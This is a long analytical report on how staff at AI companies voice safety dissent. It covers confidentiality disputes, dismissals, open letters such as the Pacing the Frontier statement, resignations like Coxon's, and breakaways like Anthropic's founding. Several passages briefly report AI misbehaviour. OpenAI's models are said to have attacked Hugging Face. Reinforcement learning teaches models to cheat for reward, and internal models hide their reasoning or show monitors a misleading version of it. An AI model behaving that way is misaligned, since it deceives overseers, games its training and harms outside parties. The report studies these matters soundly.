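### Why safety work and secrecy conflict

Safety staff have good reasons to consult outsiders. Few people study how to monitor advanced models, and many of them work for other companies or non-profits. Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI. Negotiating an agreement between companies to avoid certain designs also requires talking to outsiders.

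OpenAI also has good reasons for secrecy. A rival that learned how a new model works could copy it, and many outsiders who advise one company also deal with its competitors. OpenAI had grounds to fear spying, too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI had been arrested a few weeks earlier.

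These needs are harder to reconcile because trade secrets and safety evidence often overlap. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a source who told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. Astra's design illustrates this. A method that makes a model more capable by hiding its reasoning would be valuable to competitors, and it is also what a safety researcher would most want to discuss.

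A vague confidentiality rule makes this worse. If a company forbids employees to tell outsiders how its models are built but lets them discuss test results, an employee can talk about the results without fear. If the rule only requires her to handle sensitive information appropriately, and she can be dismissed for a mistake, she will probably avoid the whole subject, including conversations the company would have been happy to allow. The most conscientious employees may also be the most cautious, while someone determined to leak will do so under either rule.

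A clear rule can still be too restrictive, as a ban on all outside contact would be. Anthropic's rule is that staff should share information with METR's embedded team, except in named categories such as customer data and model architecture. Employees can follow this rule without guessing what they may share. But it prevents them from discussing in detail the type of risk that worried Balesni and Korbak, so an Anthropic employee with the same concern would still need special permission.

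No company can write a rule for every case in advance, and the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent. A company could instead name someone who must answer employees' requests quickly and in writing, and promise not to punish employees who follow the answers. Balesni's account shows why the answers should be in writing. If he had written permission listing what he could tell Greenblatt and by what means, he and OpenAI could at least argue about whether he had stayed within it.

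### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner was a member of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report that both had allegedly leaked confidential information.

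Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. According to the version in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a team had gone through all his communications to find it. He said OpenAI also objected to his telling a think tank and a friend that very advanced AI would probably become a government project. He said such conversations were normal at the company. He believed he was really dismissed because of his security memo to board members, though OpenAI denied this.

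OpenAI may have had another motive for dismissing Aschenbrenner. He was reportedly an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier, and he appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer. This makes it harder to treat his dismissal simply as punishment for a safety warning.

In both disputes, OpenAI searched private or internal messages, found contact with outside researchers and said this contact had broken the rules, while the employees said it was normal. The main difference is what the employees were told. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which actions had led to his dismissal, so he could answer in public, and his answer made OpenAI look worse. Mowshowitz suggested that this experience might have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals. If it did, the company protected itself by saying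 less, but left remaining staff unsure what they must avoid.

The two disputes show that OpenAI staff had reason to ask for a clear rule on outside contact well before October 2026. They are not enough to establish a pattern of retaliation, particularly since OpenAI's evidence is not public in either.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he has a stake in the dispute and the colleagues are anonymous. Former OpenAI employees who commented publicly also expected the dismissals to discourage dissent, though this was mostly a prediction. Mowshowitz noticed that people still at OpenAI had said nothing in public about the case. Their silence could come from fear or from ordinary reluctance to discuss why a colleague lost their job.

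In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, some of the caution that staff feel now began long before the three dismissals.

No published survey or count compares how freely OpenAI's staff spoke before and after October 2026. The usage figures that AIWI wants companies to publish would help, as would the number of OpenAI researchers who work with outside groups. A fall in reports could mean that staff were afraid or that they had fewer problems to report. A fall at OpenAI without a similar one at Anthropic or Google DeepMind would more strongly suggest fear, especially if employees also became less willing to speak to the outside assessors.

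## Petitions and organised pressure by staff

If a committee or reporting channel doesn't resolve an employee's concern, she can look for colleagues who share it. Staff at AI companies have acted together through open letters, group chats, political donations and, at Google, a union drive. Any employee can join and the demands are usually public, but nobody at the company has to answer them, and executives still decide whether to meet them. Participants' main protection is their number, since a company can dismiss three researchers much more easily than three hundred. A long list of names also reduces Hirschman's problem of each person waiting for others to protest first.

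### Where the leverage comes from

Staff can put pressure on an AI company mainly because it would struggle to replace them. Few people can do the highly specialised research needed to improve its models. In 2025, competition for the best researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people.

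The clearest case of staff succeeding by threatening to leave came in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated. They could have gone to Microsoft, and OpenAI could not have run without them. A dozen safety researchers who object to a launch have less leverage, because the company could keep building models without them and would hear fewer objections once they left.

Researchers also have public credibility, because politicians can more easily dismiss a lobbyist as self-interested than an engineer who criticises the industry that pays her. Their employers mostly let them post freely on X. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations into the technology, according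 to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request of the US government was that it back international work on the technical and governance tools the world would need to "deliberately pace" development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

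Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party, but not a pause itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, although CNN's headline was *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

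The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The website soon listed 1,171, and SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* later put the total above 1,300. On 28 July Andrew Trask compared the names on the site with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer. Mowshowitz published Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

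| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn counts are rough, and they include every kind of job, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

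The mild wording let people with quite different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. Another OpenAI employee signed but said they did not favour stopping.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the signatories had conceded too much to get such broad support. He objected to their saying that a good outcome was "not guaranteed", when experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He also doubted that security measures or oversight, which they listed among the things extra time would allow, could contain a machine that improves itself. He wanted them to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but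 thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, but that this one appealed to a government unwilling to give international bodies control over a technology with military uses. Another commenter, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they give officials political cover to act.

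Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes central control of AI more generally. On the day the statement appeared, he published an op-ed asking whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or available to everyone, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In September, responding to Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, he wrote that every lab had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking others to do the same. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) adds that he cited the "significant liability" companies face for harm.

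His example is some evidence that a company can slow down alone, at least for one product. The argument from liability is strongest for ordinary faults, where a company has to pay for harming its customers. It is weaker for the danger the signatories had in mind, because a careful company could still suffer from a rival's mistake, and no company could pay damages for a catastrophe on that scale.

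### When the chief executive signs

Whether the statement counts as internal dissent depends on where the signatory works. It hardly does at Anthropic, which publicly supported the petition and whose chief executive signed it. The company had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. OpenAI also endorsed the idea, and Altman said in a podcast interview on the day of publication that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

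Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. Meta declined to comment. An engineer at Meta who signed therefore took a position her employer had not, and within weeks her chief executive was arguing against something close to it. Meta's chief scientist was in the same situation, so a signer's seniority alone does not show whether signing was dissent.

Executives' signatures brought attention and made it safer for junior staff to sign, but they make the totals harder to interpret. The share of staff who signed at Anthropic was about three times the share at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees may have been more worried, or they may have found it easy to sign alongside their chief executive.

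Management also gave up very little by signing. The request was addressed to Washington, and no company had to change anything until a government acted. The executives may still have been sincere, since companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a slowdown among themselves. But signing a petition for Anthropic to restore its pause commitment, or for OpenAI to publish how often leadership overrules the Safety Advisory Group, would have been a harder test for them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, came closest to making such a demand. In a comment on his signature, he said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

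### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that pressures the companies. It had begun as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". In Hirschman's terms, she wanted them to use voice while they still had the option of exit.

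The report on the launch did not say how many people had joined or what they would do if a company broke a promise. A group like this could compare each amendment with the old text, agree which changes matter and raise the same objection at several companies at once. Executives would find it harder to claim that staff at rival companies accept weaker commitments.

Confidentiality would also limit the coalition, because a member who showed the others an internal test result could lose her job. Members could not enforce a goal that the company had already described as non-binding. The coalition is probably best placed to act on promises that anyone can check from public documents, such as a deadline for publishing a risk report.

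### The November dispute over unreleased models

By September, AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, six employees told the New York Times. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of control, while others wanted training to stop entirely.

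Their worries were partly technical. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can teach it to cheat to get a higher score. Sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that they no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

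An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

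The account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and neither company denied in its published reply that the debate was taking place. But readers cannot tell how many employees hold each view, how senior they are, or whether anyone raised the objection with a committee that could act on it.

Anthropic's point is an argument against keeping models internal as a safety measure. Customers and independent researchers could not find faults in a model they never saw, while the company might still be using it to write code and run experiments. Stopping training would avoid that problem, but staff who want this have weaker formal means of pursuing it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit power to halt releases, but its power over training is less certain, and Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in narrow circumstances.

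### What staff pressure has changed

The best evidence that staff pressure has an effect comes from OpenAI's political activity. Greg Brockman, the company's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports policies friendly to the AI industry. Some researchers had openly criticised the group, and some current and former OpenAI employees had donated to a rival. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

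An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal debate was good, but that the company's policy was ultimately driven by what it saw in its own technology and how quickly its capabilities were advancing. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and now preferred to shape rules they saw as inevitable. These explanations may all be true, and staff have as much interest in claiming credit as the company has in denying it. The donation is stronger evidence of staff influence, because the critics had singled out that group and one person made the decision. However, the backlash also gave Brockman a reason to stop.

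A comparison between companies also suggests that the chief executive's view influences policy more than the number of staff who sign, though with so few companies this is weak evidence. SpaceX was the company missing from the July statement, yet Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's proposal in September. A substantial number of Meta employees had signed, including the chief scientist, but Zuckerberg still distanced the company from a coordinated slowdown.

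None of these decisions restored a safety commitment that a company had weakened. Political spending and support for a bill involve public choices with specific dates, which may make them easier for staff to organise around than an edit to a footnote in a safety framework.

Some policymakers in Washington complain that AI companies switch between opposing and supporting the same proposal. One source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and pointing to the September accord. The complaint is partly fair, because a government negotiating with a company needs to know that the company's position will last. But executives would have less need to reverse a position if they consulted their researchers before taking it.

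### Letters about military work

Staff campaigns against military contracts have a longer history. In 2019, widespread employee opposition led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Palantir took over the work, and the Pentagon has since used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven, according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*. In 2024, however, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

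In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting their rival Anthropic in its dispute with the US Defense Department over how the military could use Anthropic's models. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reported more than 600 signatures, while Obsolete counted nearly 1,000 participants from Google and over 100 from OpenAI. WrittenlyHub argued that Anthropic's own employees did not need to organise because their leaders had already taken the position they wanted.

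Anthropic lost the contract anyway. Curi reports that the company's researchers complicated its later attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon, but does not say how. This may be the closest staff have come to holding an AI company to a limit it had set for itself. It also suggests that employees can make it harder for leaders to compromise, even when they had previously agreed with those leaders.

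Tech Policy Press' *Tech workers are fighting against Silicon Valley's AI push* reported that some Google DeepMind staff have pushed for a union to gain more control over the technology. Unlike a petition, a recognised union would give them a standing organisation that management had to deal with. But tech workers have felt less secure since layoffs began in late 2022, and AI companies now promise to automate programming. Top researchers are still scarce, though Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose leverage over time. If AI takes over much of the research, as the July signatories warned it soon might, companies will have less to fear from researchers who threaten to leave.

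## Resignations and breakaway companies

Most people who leave an AI company over safety leave alone. Occasionally there is a schism, in which a group leaves together over a disagreement of principle and founds a rival. A group of OpenAI staff founded Anthropic this way in 2021. Social psychologists have studied schisms mainly in churches and political parties, and their findings help explain why only some disputes end in a split.

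### How a disagreement becomes a schism

The psychologist Fabio Sani and his colleagues based their account on two cases. In February 1991 the Italian Communist Party changed its name to the Democratic Party of the Left, and a minority left to found Communist Refoundation. In November 1992 the Church of England voted to ordain women as priests, and several hundred clergy later resigned.

Self-categorisation theory, a leading account of group behaviour, has trouble explaining such splits because it implies that people who share a group identity should come to agree. Sani and Reicher, in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, studied opponents of women's ordination to explain why group members sometimes fail to agree. Members can care equally about a group and still argue about what it stands for. Supporters of ordination thought it followed from what the Church already believed, while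 opponents thought it broke with something essential to the Church, so each side could see itself as loyal.

The model that came out of this work has four steps:

1. The group makes a change that some members think contradicts its core identity.
2. Those members conclude that it is no longer the group they joined.
3. They feel less attached to it, and it seems to them less like a single, united body.
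4. They start wanting to leave as a faction, though less so if they feel they can still be heard.

Sani and Todman (2002), in *Should we stay or should we go*, tested an early version of the model on 211 Church of England officials who opposed women's ordination. As the model predicted, officials who thought the change had subverted the Church's identity were more inclined to leave. Two other beliefs accounted for this link: that they could not voice dissent, and that the Church was no longer a coherent group. In 2005, Sani refined the model by treating the ability to voice dissent as a condition that weakens or strengthens the last step towards leaving.

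The study measured only what people intended to do. It also cannot rule out that an official first decided to leave and then described the Church as having betrayed its past and refused to listen to him. The Church also gave opponents an option besides arguing or leaving, since parishes that rejected women priests could ask for oversight by a bishop who shared their view. An AI company seems unlikely to do the same, because a safety team cannot stay in the company and work under its own release rules.

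In *The formation of breakaway organizations*, Dyck and Starke (1999) drew on interviews at 11 organisations that had lost a group of members and identified six stages: relative harmony, idea development, change, resistance, intense conflict and exit. Five trigger events moved the organisations through these stages. If this sequence is right, leaders have some time to settle the dispute between the first resistance and the final break. But because all 11 organisations had lost a group, the interviews cannot show how often resistance dies down instead.

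### The departures that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and several others also left, and together they founded Anthropic. Anthropic has presented itself ever since as more safety-minded than OpenAI, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Gambling with our lives*.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei denied that he and his co-founders had left OpenAI because of Microsoft's investment or because they opposed selling AI products. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

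The journalist Karen Hao gives a harsher account in *Empire of AI* (2025). She reports that several of those who left, including Amodei, had complained to individual board members about Sam Altman. They believed he had already decided on the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, while letting objectors think they could still influence the decisions. Amodei then asked Kaplan, and later a wider circle, whether they needed to keep fighting for better safety practices at OpenAI or could pursue their own vision elsewhere.

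Hao's version fits Sani's model well, particularly on voice. In the model, voice depends on whether members *feel* heard, so a leader can delay a split by consulting people whose advice he does not intend to take, but only until they find out. Her account also roughly follows Dyck and Starke's stages, although almost any quarrel can be sorted into stages afterwards. Amodei's version fits less well, because a person can leave to pursue a different vision without thinking that anyone has betrayed the old one.

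Some doubt that the founders were OpenAI's cautious faction. Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kaplan led the research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and size. When Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all of them at once, while some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. He thought OpenAI should build the model quickly but not release it immediately. The founders' quarrel with Altman was therefore probably more about when to release models and who decided than about how fast to build them. Hao concludes that it was about both safety and power.

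The scaling laws also gave the group a practical reason to hurry. Each new generation of models would cost much more than the last, so a breakaway that waited might never catch up. Sani's model includes no such time pressure. A dissident priest can take years to decide and does not need large amounts of capital to leave. In AI, a group with a strong grievance but no investors will probably scatter among existing companies, while one with good investors may found a new company even if its grievance is weaker.

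### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This safety commitment was unusually measurable, but only by people inside the company.

Both leaders announced their departures in May 2024, six months after Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and then backed his return. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He said his team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that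 OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its work into other research groups. Leike's account follows the model closely. The company had said this research was a priority, he came to believe it was not, and he had argued about it without success. But the team did not leave as a group. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. In June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Some of their colleagues stayed at OpenAI.

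Leike's move also shows how an earlier breakaway changes later disputes. Anthropic's founders had to raise money and build a company when they left OpenAI, but by 2024 a frustrated safety researcher could take a job at Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over its alignment work after Leike, made the same move that August, although he said it was not for lack of support at OpenAI. Hirschman expected voice to weaken in this situation, because those who care most about a problem have somewhere else to go.

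### Why Jacob Coxon left Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked on pretraining since 2023. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon*. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and said he was leaving the industry altogether.

He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff had internalized them but felt trapped in the race. Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026) reported that he called the result "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

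Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, but he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure it faced, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

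Mint reports that before resigning, Coxon took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He also consulted Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had organised the "Right to Warn" letter, and Kokotajlo told him that quitting was the right decision. In an interview that The Irish Times reprinted, Coxon described a gradual emotional change until "eventually it kind of snapped", and said incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made his fears worse.

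He had been at Anthropic for four months, and equity there does not start to vest until six. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he therefore gave his up, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He said he no longer had anything to gain by talking up Anthropic's value. That answers the common suspicion that warnings of extinction are a way to advertise the technology's power.

In the same interview, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected it to, because he believed companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which he said helped people justify pushing ahead. His account is useful evidence of how staff reason, but it does not establish that Anthropic broke any commitment.

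Sani's model fits this case badly. Coxon objected to what Anthropic had been from the start, a company that builds dangerous technology because others would build it less carefully, and not to a change in what it was. He also left alone and did not found a new group. Anthropic's decision in February 2026, three months before Coxon arrived, to drop its pause commitment looks most like the ordination vote. Critics thought it broke a founding promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, much as supporters of ordination argued that they were applying the Church's existing beliefs. No breakaway appears to have followed. Perhaps most staff accepted his reading, or perhaps they disliked the change but thought every other company was worse. Sani's model leaves out how members compare their group with its rivals, which may matter more in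 AI than in a church.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Within a day, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low but that he worried about later systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams.

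Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He believes researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He said companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors, as Nolan reported.

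These replies made Coxon's claims much harder to dismiss. A pretraining researcher with four months at the company could have misunderstood its safety work, but the head of alignment science was unlikely to. The researchers therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about whether to keep working there. Researchers might stay to make superintelligence safer if they think the industry will build it regardless, or leave if they think each company's participation sustains the race.

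### The testimony and Anthropic's response

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills, including one that would pay whistleblowers a share of fines resulting from their reports. He said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and called the companies "extremely reckless", according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. He also said nobody yet knew how to control any AI system. When asked about a proposed "kill switch" for rogue systems, he said it might help in the short term, but that development of the most advanced models had to slow down.

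Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave similar warnings by video. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The company representatives, who also appeared remotely, had to respond in public to questions about the dangers Coxon had raised. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published procedures require this. The British Parliament also invited Coxon to give evidence, according to Koopman (2026) in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*.

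Anthropic did not immediately comment when Coxon resigned. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, said at the hearing that getting AI wrong would have real consequences and that the company welcomed "smart regulation". His remarks do not answer Coxon's main charge, that a company in a race cannot act responsibly however sincere its staff are.

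In an essay published four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. This was much of what Coxon had wanted, but Amodei was proposing that companies slow down together, and Anthropic kept building models in the meantime.

### What a resignation does to those who remain

The Irish Times published the best evidence that Coxon's exit emboldened others, based on interviews with a dozen employees across several companies. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

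It is harder to say how much of this Coxon caused. More than 1,300 employees had already signed the July statement on pacing AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed many of them. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had endorsed voluntary slowdowns and binding rules two days before Coxon resigned. Coxon probably gave people an occasion to say what they already thought. That still matters, because staff had held back for fear of seeming alarmist, and each person who spoke made it easier for the next.

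Resignations can also have the opposite effect and remove the strongest objectors. This is harder to observe because nobody reports arguments that no longer happen. The Superalignment departures are the clearest example. Leike had the rank to demand computing power for safety research. After he left, OpenAI had neither his team nor anyone whose main job was to hold it to the 20% promise. His public criticism drew attention to the shortfall but did not restore the team. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI earlier, were even more senior as a group and included a vice president with direct access to board members.

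The balance therefore depends a good deal on who leaves. Coxon was a recent arrival who worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic's internal opposition lost little when he left, and his posts reached a very large audience. Leike's exit also made news, but OpenAI's safety staff lost their most senior advocate. On this evidence, a resignation most helps those who stay when the person leaving has little influence inside the company and can attract attention outside it, and when senior colleagues are willing to confirm that person's account. Few resignations are likely to meet all these conditions, and a second warning like Coxon's would probably attract less notice than the first.

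### Whether a breakaway spreads safety norms or adds a competitor

Anthropic's founders hoped that a successful company with strict safety practices would push others to copy them, which Amodei has described as a "race to the top". The best evidence for this effect is the spread of safety frameworks. OpenAI published its own three months after Anthropic's, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and other companies came later. Anthropic was not solely responsible, since METR had also promoted the idea and governments had started asking for such policies. But because Anthropic was already selling models under a published safety policy, it was difficult for its rivals to claim that such a policy was impractical.

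Anthropic also held back its first model, Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, and used it for safety research. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's staff had heard Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told them to launch one within weeks. That chatbot was ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. OpenAI might well have released a chatbot soon anyway, but the story suggests that a breakaway can add competitive pressure merely by existing, even when it holds back its own model.

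Later Anthropic competed more openly. In 2023 it told investors that it planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and in October 2024 it beat OpenAI to releasing an AI agent that could operate a computer. Its defenders argue that a company has to build leading models to study them and to influence others. That may be true, but any breakaway company could use the same argument against slowing down.

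The competition eventually affected the norms themselves. Anthropic helped to establish the pause commitment as part of a safety framework, then dropped it in 2026, partly because it did not want to stop while less careful developers continued, including the company its founders had left. A breakaway company's promises are therefore likely to last longest when they barely slow it down, as with publishing a risk report, and to be hardest to keep when they require it to fall behind competitors.

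## What formal dissent procedures have achieved in other fields

AI companies have published almost nothing about how often their staff object formally or what happens afterwards. Some older organisations have had formal dissent procedures for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NASA and the US State Department each have a written procedure, and the NRC has studied its own in some detail. Psychologists have also tested whether disagreement improves group decisions.

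### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

An organisation that wants disagreement can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's favoured option regardless of their own view. The role seems safe for the advocate, because colleagues can hardly resent someone for doing an assigned job.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other members of her group, but that the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, two members shared her preference for a low sum. In one condition a third member, person B, also agreed. In the others B argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it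 or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, and he used the same arguments in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and separated original thoughts from paraphrases of what others had said.

People who faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent did more to widen their thinking. Perhaps they discounted the advocate because they did not know what he really believed. To test this, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, told some groups that the advocate agreed with his assigned position, told others that he disagreed, and left the rest uninformed. This time the researchers also measured the quantity and quality of the groups' solutions. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions of the role, so being assigned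 the role reduced an advocate's influence even when he believed his own argument.

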